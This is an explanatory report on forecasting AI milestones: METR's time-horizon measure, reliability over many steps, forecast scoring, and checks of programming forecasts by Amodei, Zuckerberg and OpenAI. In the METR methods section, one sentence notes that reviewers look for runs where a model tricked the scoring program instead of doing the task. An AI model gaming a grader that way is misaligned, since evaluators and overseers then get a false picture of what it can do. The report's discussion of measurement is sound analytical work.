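# Forecasting AI milestones through 2030: agents that work on screens and robots that work in the physical world

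## What is forecast, and how a forecast is scored

A forecast of an AI milestone is a claim about when AI systems will be able to do a piece of work, or when they will do a given amount of it. Researchers have published such claims since the field began in the 1950s. Companies now cite them when they raise money, and governments cite them when they plan for changes in employment. The forecasts through 2030 concern work that agents do on screens and work that robots do in the physical world.

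A screen-based agent is an AI system that does multi-step work entirely through software, by reading, writing, running code and operating programs. For example, if a customer complains that her phone company charged her twice for the same month, the agent reads her message, finds the account, compares the invoices with the payments, applies the refund rule, issues the credit and writes back.

The other kind, an embodied system, acts through a robot arm, a humanoid robot, a self-driving car or some other machine that moves. A robot that unloads a dishwasher has to open the door, pull out the rack, tell a glass from a bowl, grip each one without breaking it and find the right cupboard, perhaps in a kitchen that was not in its training data. If the robot breaks a glass, nobody can undo the mistake, whereas the company can usually reverse a wrong refund.

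### Five milestones

"AI can resolve billing complaints" can refer to any of five milestones, and AI may reach one of them years before another. The figures in the table are invented, but a usable forecast must include figures like these.

| Milestone | Billing complaint | Dishwasher |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated once | An agent settles one real complaint from start to finish | A robot empties one machine in a laboratory kitchen |
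| Reliable | It settles 99 of 100 ordinary complaints without help | It empties 99 of 100 loads in unfamiliar kitchens, without help or breakage |
| On sale | Any phone company can buy it | A household can order one and receive it |
| Widely used | Agents settle half of a country's billing complaints | One household in ten owns such a robot |
| Visible in employment | Statistics show fewer billing clerks than the earlier trend implied | Statistics show fewer hours of paid housework |

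Demonstration and reliability are capability milestones. Each is the first date on which a system demonstrably does a defined task, and for reliability the definition includes a success rate. Sale and wide use are deployment milestones, the dates on which such systems do a stated amount of paid or everyday work. The order can vary. For example, a company can sell a household robot before it is reliable and have a person control it remotely (teleoperation) when it can't do a task itself.

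In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) divide forecasts more coarsely, into those about capability, deployment and societal transformation. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They observe that computer scientists usually forecast capability and economists usually forecast transformation, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

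People disagree about how far apart the milestones lie. Sarma and colleagues report that American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the first measures an economic effect and the second measures sign-ups. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, estimates that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. He allows twenty years or more for software to spread, longer for hardware, and over fifty years of deployment at scale before a technology reshapes the economy. When a reader objected that the cycles are getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had thought so in every one of his examples.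 But he picked the examples, and they cannot settle whether software that anyone can open in a browser will spread at the old pace.

He has at least separated the milestones in his own forecasts. In 2018 he predicted that a robot able to find its way around almost any American home would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, sold as an expensive product no earlier than 2030, and sold as an affordable one no earlier than 2035. Any of these dates could answer the question of when home robots will arrive.

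### Reliability over many steps

A single success is weak evidence that a system is reliable, because errors compound over the steps of a task. If a task has n steps, and each step succeeds with probability p regardless of how the others turn out, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 20-step task succeeds 36% of the time at 95% per step, and 82% of the time at 99% per step. To succeed in 99 runs out of 100, the system needs about 99.95% per step.

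The formula is a first approximation, because real failures cluster and systems can recover from some of them. An agent that misreads one type of invoice will fail on every complaint that involves it and do well on the rest, so more whole tasks succeed than pⁿ gives for the same average p. If an agent catches and repairs four out of five of its failed steps, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99% (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8), and its success rate on the 20-step task rises from 36% to 82%. How much a system can recover depends on the work, since a robot can retry a missed grip but can't continue after dropping a glass.

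Researchers see the same gap when they run one task several times. Pass@k counts the task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k counts it only if all of them do. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, it scores almost 100% on pass@5 and 33% on pass^5. One successful attempt is enough for a promotional video, but a phone company that has an agent handle its complaints needs something close to pass^k.

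*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) compares successive models on this and related measures. Reliability had improved less than accuracy. It rose moderately on τ-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, and barely at all on GAIA, which poses questions for a general assistant. Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust, but often less consistent from one run to the next. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the results are still a reason to ask what success rate a forecaster had in mind. The time horizon includes that rate by definition, since it is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate.

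### The forms of a forecast

The simplest forecast is a single date, such as "robots will unload dishwashers by 2028". This is hard to interpret because the speaker may mean an even chance, a best case or a target for the engineers. A median with a range is more informative. "Median 2031, 80% range 2028 to 2042" means the forecaster sees an even chance that the milestone is reached by 2031, and an 80% chance that it is reached between 2028 and 2042.

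A third form is the probability that a milestone will be reached by a given date, and two or three of these show roughly how the probability rises over time. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that as of February 2026, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus on average gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

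Brooks mostly uses NET ("no earlier than") dates, which claim only that something will not happen before a given year. Under the rules he set in *predictions scorecard*, a NET 2019 forecast was right if the event had not happened by the end of 2018, and a BY 2018 forecast was right if the event had happened by then. Together, the two kinds of date make a window, as in his forecast that dexterous robot hands will be generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040.

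A NET ("no earlier than") date on its own is wrong only if the event happens before that date. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks says he now thinks his dates for people on Mars, NET 2032 and NET 2036, were "wildly optimistic", yet he still expects to mark them as not wrong. A long list of correct NET dates is therefore good evidence that people who promised earlier dates were wrong, but weak evidence about when the events will happen.

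### Who makes forecasts, and why

Heads of AI and robot companies see unreleased systems before anyone else. 80,000 Hours counts AI company leaders among the forecasters who have been most right about recent progress, but says they have been too optimistic and notes that they have funds to raise. Sarma and colleagues point out that it is circular to treat companies' spending as independent support for their dates, even though few people invest billions in something they do not expect, because the firms that invest the most are often the ones that make the boldest claims. They add that a firm may also spend simply because it fears a rival will get there first. A published date can also become a target, as happened with Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule that the industry worked to keep.

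Analysts at banks and market-research firms tend to forecast unit sales and revenue because their clients want figures for planning. Reports that predict a large market are also easier to sell, so the assumptions behind their forecasts are worth checking closely.

Expert panels have less commercial interest in what they forecast. Researchers know the technology, but publishing papers gives them little practice in forecasting, and people who are hopeful about a field are more likely to enter it. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments, are practiced at forecasting but know less about the technology. Platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold reward accuracy with points or winnings from bets. On real-money markets, a bet on 2040 ties up the stake until 2040, so few people trade on distant questions, and a rich participant with an interest in AI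 companies can move the price.

A platform also has to define exactly what counts, and the definition affects the date. Sarma and colleagues think platforms' narrower targets probably make their dates earlier than those from surveys. 80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus definition of AGI too strict because it requires general robotic abilities, and too loose because it doesn't require the ability to work on a long project. The forecast date on that question depends on whichever condition is met last, which at present may well be the robotics requirement.

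### Hits, Brier scores and slippage

The simplest way to score a forecast is to mark it right or wrong against its resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether it came true. For example, "A robot will unload a dishwasher by the end of 2027" needs criteria covering whether a laboratory kitchen counts, whether a person may steer the robot, how many plates it may break, and who checks. If nobody settles these points beforehand, the forecaster and a critic can both claim to have been right.

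Probability forecasts are scored with the Brier score, (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while one who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way.

One forecast is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, so scorers average over many. Suppose three of ten product launches happen on time. A forecaster who gave each launch a 90% chance of being on time averages 0.57, while one who gave each a 30% chance averages 0.21, which is better. The second forecaster is well calibrated, since three in ten launches were on time, but could not tell which companies would be on time. A forecaster who could tell would score even lower.

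The score squares the error so that a forecaster does best by announcing the probability she believes. If she believes q and announces p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q.

Neither measure works until the date has passed, but slippage can be computed as soon as somebody revises a target. It is the number of months the target date moved later, divided by the number of months between the two statements. If a company promised in mid-2023 to deliver its robot at the end of 2025, and 30 months later promises it for the end of 2027, slippage is 24/30 = 0.8. A slippage of 0 means the date hasn't moved, 1 means the target is as far away as it was at the first statement, and above 1 means it is farther away. If slippage stays at 0.8, each month of waiting brings the robot only a fifth of a month closer, so it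 would arrive after 120 more months instead of the promised 24.

Extrapolating from two statements in this way is unreliable, and slippage can change sign. The Metaculus median for AGI shown to users in 2020 was about 2070. By early 2026 it was about 2033, a slippage of roughly −6. But in the twelve months to February 2026, the median moved two years later, a slippage of 2. Older forecasts of AGI look more like a slippage of 1. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked, though Sarma and colleagues, who cite the analysis, warn that its dataset is small.

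### How reliable the methods have been

Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, found no resolved forecasts of AGI itself to calibrate against. They rate the various signals on consistency and independence, not accuracy. They rank growth in computing power, capital investment and the general move towards earlier dates highest, and specific dates and forecasts of economic impact lowest. Their review is not a systematic survey of the literature, and language models drafted most of the text, though the researchers checked it.

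Each forecasting method has a different weakness. Surveys are sensitive to wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of the 69-year gap may be time for deployment, which the second question requires. An occupation is a set of tasks, so 80,000 Hours suspects that some respondents had not thought the questions through. Models that derive a date from computing power depend on estimates that vary by orders of magnitude, such as the computing capacity of the brain. Trend extrapolation is based on data but assumes that the trend will continue.

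Forecasting platforms have the best record on short, well-specified questions, but nobody knows whether that skill carries over to distant ones. In the most useful direct comparison, which was small, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were best calibrated, while superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, underestimated progress by the widest margin and were still too low in the second year. The comparison covered only software taking tests, so it doesn't show how accurate forecasts about robots are.

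Scoring formulas cannot fix some problems with track records. The most common is vague wording, because terms such as "autonomous" or "widely available" can be interpreted to fit the result. Forecasters also often score their own forecasts. In mid-2026 Brooks declared seven of his forecasts settled before their dates. For one, on driverless taxis in 50 large American cities, he also relaxed the criterion to include cars that a remote operator can help. This change made the forecast easier to refute, so it did not favour him, but readers still depend on his judgement of what counts, even though he runs a robot company.

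The last problem is that people remember forecasts selectively. If 80 people each pick a year at random from the next ten, about eight will be right, and journalists will call those eight. Bad forecasts are remembered selectively too. Sarma and colleagues note that later writers commonly exaggerate the early hype about AI, which came from a few prominent people, while others at the time, including Claude Shannon, were much more cautious.

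## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI completes on a screen

Most test scores stop at 100%, but forecasters need a quantity that can keep growing if they are to extrapolate a trend. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person needs for it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure as the 50% time horizon. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Many forecasts about screen-based agents, including when AI could replace programmers, extrapolate this trend.

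### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts from a set of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can check the result of each task. The tasks in the original set take a person between one second and 16 hours.

METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years of experience on average, but they start each task without background knowledge, like a new hire. The length of a task is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

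Next, METR gives the same tasks to a model, along with software that lets it use tools and work in many steps. The model attempts each task six times. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

Success rates usually fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to them:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the task's length, p(t) is the predicted chance of success, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by e^β. On METR's original tasks, β averaged about 0.6, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon and this slope would complete 90% of five-minute tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

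The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. With β at 0.6, it is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, but the ratio differs between models. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its 50% horizon was a record, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

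METR plots the time horizons of record-setting models against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

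### How precise the values are

In January 2026 METR re-estimated its horizons with a larger set of 228 tasks. The table shows some of the results in order of model release, with METR's confidence intervals. The value for Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its current values for the earlier models differ somewhat from those shown.

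| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h |

The intervals are widest for the best models because METR is running out of tasks that these models fail. To find the length at which success drops to 50%, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the data put hardly any upper limit on its horizon. Its interval spans 3.7 doublings, which is about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. When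 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

The doubling time depends on which models and tasks go into the fit:

| Models in the fit | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

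People who quote a doubling time of seven months and people who quote four are therefore mostly describing different periods. (The enlarged set's figure since 2019 reuses the old estimates for the earliest models.)

Part of the apparent speed-up may come from the measure itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through this range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, within the periods of fastest doubling. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises with human time roughly as METR assumes.

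The human timings are another weak point. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. Timing errors matter a lot for the horizons and probably much less for the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that an error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope could change if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

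METR published its next update on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful.

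### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon doubles every D months, the date on which it reaches a target length is:

date = start + D × log₂(target length / current length)

Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. Eight hours is 2.58 times as long, so reaching it takes log₂(2.58), or about 1.4, doublings. That would take 5.5 months at four months per doubling, until late October 2026, or 9.6 months at seven months per doubling, until late February 2027. METR plots its trend by model release date, not by the date it publishes a measurement, so starting from the model's release would make both dates slightly earlier.

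An error in the starting horizon has a limited effect on the forecast date because the formula uses the horizon's logarithm. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter, reaching the target would take 1.2 more doublings, or five to eight more months. An error in the doubling time, D, matters more for distant targets because it applies to every remaining doubling.

The formula also assumes that D stays constant, and it may not. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of test scores, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its report of 5 November, covered in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to the use of AI in research. The technology writer Naam, in *The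 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano trace much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also found an acceleration, but mainly in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in both fields, which makes it easier to train models, so D may be longer in other work.

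### What the panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute put the eight-hour question to a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these median answers:

| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year in which the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours |
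|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 h | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 h | 2028 |
| Public | 3 h | 2037 |

All three groups expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours later than either extrapolation does. The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching the 3.4 hours they forecast for December would require a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would pass eight hours around September 2027, sooner than they expected. Perhaps they expected a sharp slowdown after 2026, or doubted that METR could measure so long a horizon. With β at 0.6, an 80% horizon of eight hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, well beyond the 16-hour limit.

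The forecasts for the end of 2026 looked too low even before the survey closed. On 8 May, METR added Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, already above the public's median forecast and about 20 minutes below the experts'. Naam gives four hours for the same model, which would put it above all three groups' medians. Even at one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow from 3 hours 6 minutes in May to about 6.7 hours by the end of December, roughly twice what the panel expected. Naam's figures imply an even longer horizon, about nine hours for OpenAI's models in autumn 2026, if five points on Epoch AI's general index of capability still go with one doubling of the 80% horizon, as they did among the models that METR measured. However, this rule comes from the earlier trend, so it can't show that the trend has held. METR's change of tasks in November also makes the forecasts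 harder to score, because a horizon measured on new tasks is not strictly comparable with the 1.5 hours that the panel started from.

### Time horizons outside programming

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the same idea to other kinds of work. It used published scores from nine existing benchmarks instead of running new experiments, estimated how long the tasks take people, and then estimated the time horizon that best fit each model's score. Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage. For these, METR assumed the slope of 0.6 from its own tasks, so individual results are noisy.

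| Kind of work | 50% horizon in the study | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubles every 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar rate |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Computed from the distance between driver takeovers | Doubles about every 20 months |

Visual computer use means operating ordinary programs through the screen, with a mouse and keyboard. If the horizon for software was 100 minutes, the horizon for visual computer use was one to two and a half minutes. Inaccurate clicking explains part of the gap. The OSWorld benchmark paper reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures examined. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read the text of a web page directly.

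The formula converts this gap into a delay. A factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings and a factor of 100 is 6.6, so computer use trails programming by 21 to 27 months if horizons double every four months, and by 37 to 46 months if they double every seven. That is about two to four years; METR's own estimate was about two. If both horizons keep growing at the same rate, the delay stays the same. An agent that handles billing complaints through a company's old software may therefore arrive years after one that does equally long programming tasks. However, OSWorld and WebArena are weak evidence for such a long extrapolation, and METR did not know whether fields with short horizons would catch up or stall.

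For self-driving, METR used a different method, counting an hour of driving without a disengagement (the driver taking over from the software) as success at a one-hour task. It took the average distance between disengagements from a website that collects reports by Tesla drivers, and converted it to time by assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, half of all drives last at least ln(2), or 69%, of the average time between disengagements without one. A car that averages 60 minutes between disengagements would therefore have a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes.

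The Tesla horizon grew by 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, it would grow about 5-fold in four years, compared with more than 100-fold for a horizon that doubles every seven months and about 4,000-fold for one that doubles every four months. The Tesla rate is not a reliable guide to the general speed of physical AI, because drivers may switch the system on only where they trust it, and METR thought that Waymo, which did not publish the necessary data, was probably far ahead.

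METR published no horizon for robot arms. The study's appendix describes how METR would time 18 tasks from RLBench, a robot benchmark, by the length of their demonstrations, but it gives no horizon or growth rate. So self-driving is the study's only measured trend for an embodied system. Robots lack some of the conditions that made progress on software so fast.

### Why an eight-hour horizon is not an eight-hour job

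According to METR, an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a job, although people may read it that way because a working day has about eight hours. METR's tasks require little background knowledge, come from a few technical fields, and are cleaner than most paid work.

How long a task takes a person depends heavily on background knowledge. A programmer who knows a project well may finish in one hour what takes a newcomer several, and Naam reports estimates of up to a tenfold gap. With a tenfold gap, an eight-hour task on METR's scale could take less than an hour for the employee whom the AI would replace. AI also can't do some work at all without background knowledge. Epoch AI, writing when Claude 3.7 Sonnet led METR's chart, gave the example of email. Models could already write a good reply to a job offer, but they didn't know whether the recipient wanted the job or when she was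 free to talk. A company can supply some of this knowledge by giving the AI access to calendars and files, but recording everything an employee hears in conversation is much harder.

The choice of field matters even more. Epoch AI points out that a similar chart for chess would have given computers horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, but would not have shown whether they could do office work. By one measure, people can do about 35% of tasks in the American economy remotely, and software is a small part of those. METR adds that management and nursing, the two most common well-paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that its benchmarks hardly test.

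METR's tasks have clear instructions and involve no other people, and mistakes rarely have consequences. In real work, somebody has to decide what needs doing and whether the result is good enough. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result rather than a program scoring it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

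Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, one hour at 50% success, would be less than a minute at 99%. This is a rough extrapolation of the fitted curve. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate to 50% horizons. If they do, a hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, so a model would complete a task with 99% success two to four years after another model first completed it half the time.

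AI companies' internal figures provide the most direct test so far. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents complete the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. These rates are far below what METR's chart implies, given that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, but the rate of improvement is similar. Assuming METR's average slope for how success falls with task length, the gains imply that the horizon doubled every three to four months, although the mix of tasks may have changed over that period.

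Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This slow growth and METR's trend can both hold if agents are getting better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, as with Opus 4.5.

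OpenAI's 80% horizon would have to double 4.9 times to go from 16 minutes to eight hours. If it grew as fast as METR's, OpenAI's agents would reach eight hours on the company's own research between mid-2028 and the summer of 2029. If Naam is right that growth will be slower, it will take longer.

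## Programming: what was forecast and what happened

Several company leaders and researchers have predicted when AI would automate programming, and some of the predicted dates have passed. The forecasts are still hard to score because most don't specify whose code they cover or how often the AI has to succeed.

### Amodei: AI will write 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", referring to a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". He also said that programmers would still have to specify what an application should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design is secure (Council on Foreign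 Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He did not give a date for companies doing without programmers.

Amodei's deadline for AI to write 90% of code fell between June and September 2025. He did not say whose code he meant. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, adopts the reading most favourable to him, that he meant Anthropic's own. About seven months after the speech, Redwood estimated that AI wrote around half of the lines that Anthropic merged (added to a code base that other employees use). Only a minority of teams had reached 90%. The estimate draws partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check it.

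Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research reads the original statement as a probability of about 65% that AI would write 90% of the code within six months. On that reading, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

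The share then rose quickly. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave a lower official figure, putting Claude's share of the code merged in May at more than 80%. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Cherny was counting something else. Anthropic would presumably have said so if the share had passed 90% by May, so even the narrow version of the forecast was probably at least eight months late. No result could have refuted the twelve-month forecast, because Amodei only said "may".

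Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he doubted he would have predicted the specific direction of code. That margin is small for a forecast spanning a decade, but it is several times longer than the whole window he gave for his 90% forecast.

At Davos in January 2026 he went further and said AI might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish, which means between July 2026 and January 2027. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of the company's own research tasks that take a person four to eight hours, so the forecast looks likely to fail unless "most" is read loosely.

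### What counts as code written by AI

AI's reported share of a company's code depends on what the company counts as AI-written and which code it includes in the total. For example, a company might merge 1,000 lines of code in a day, of which AI wrote 500. Its engineers might also write 4,000 lines of scripts that they run once and discard, of which AI wrote 3,800. AI's share is then 50% of the merged code and 86% of all the code. Redwood Research thinks something like this was true of Anthropic in autumn 2025, when the share including throwaway scripts was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

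Google and Anthropic have both published the share of their code that AI writes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic counts merged code. Neither figure can settle a claim about all programming, because both companies build the models, have employees who use them heavily, and want to show that they work. Suppose companies like these produced 5% of the world's code. If AI wrote 90% of their code and 30% of everyone else's, the worldwide share would be 33%. Nobody has the worldwide figures, so the broad version of Amodei's forecast remains unresolved, although Redwood Research thinks it would look substantially worse than the narrow one.

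AI can also write a high share of the code while speeding engineers up only modestly. If an engineer spends 30% of her time writing code and AI saves her 90% of that time, she finishes the same work about 1.4 times as fast (1 / (1 − 0.3 × 0.9)), because the other 70% of her time is unchanged. Redwood Research guessed that a company where AI writes 90% of the code gets less than twice as much done per engineer. One reason is that AI makes low-value code so easy to write that engineers produce much more of it, which raises AI's share but hardly raises useful output.

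### Zuckerberg: a mid-level engineer

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer that you have at your company". He expected it to be very expensive to run at first (Fortune, 2025). When Meta announced its results on 29 January, he spoke of an assistant with the abilities of "around a good mid-level engineer" that could write code and fixes or review employees' code, according to another Fortune report (2025).

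Zuckerberg set a deadline of the end of 2025 but gave no test for whether his forecast had come true. He was arguably right if he meant that AI would match a mid-level engineer on many well-defined coding tasks, but wrong if he meant that a company could give AI that engineer's work. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model on METR's chart at the end of 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes when METR first measured it. As late as March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. These figures are for other companies' models, but Zuckerberg's forecast covered those companies too.

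### OpenAI: an automated research intern

In autumn 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave two dates for AI that does AI research. The Information reported them as September 2026 for AI at the level of a research intern and March 2028 for AI that does more advanced research.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal on time. It defined an intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate, so a few successes could satisfy it. In the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. In October, most attempts at tasks of that length still failed. Human interns also need help and often fail, so the word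 may be fair, but OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and judged the result. The evidence supports the claim that agents can do such work, but does not establish that they can do it reliably.

OpenAI's researchers use these systems heavily. By mid-August 2026, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. So many researchers took their technical problems to agents that one internal team stopped holding its help sessions. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI had far more computing power than in 2025, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still decided what to study and which results to pursue.

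### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 3 April 2025) makes dozens of claims within a single story, while most forecasts by company leaders contain one or two. In the scenario, a fictional company, OpenBrain, fully automates programming in early 2027 and then uses its AI to build superintelligence within the year. The forecasters have since stressed that 2027 was the year they considered most likely and that their medians were later. The most likely year comes before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates, so readers who thought the forecasters gave even odds of this happening by 2027 misread them.

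Early in 2026 the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025. For each number, they calculated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario, so that 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives these results, among others:

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
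| The leading company has $18 billion in annualised revenue | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much in October 2025 |
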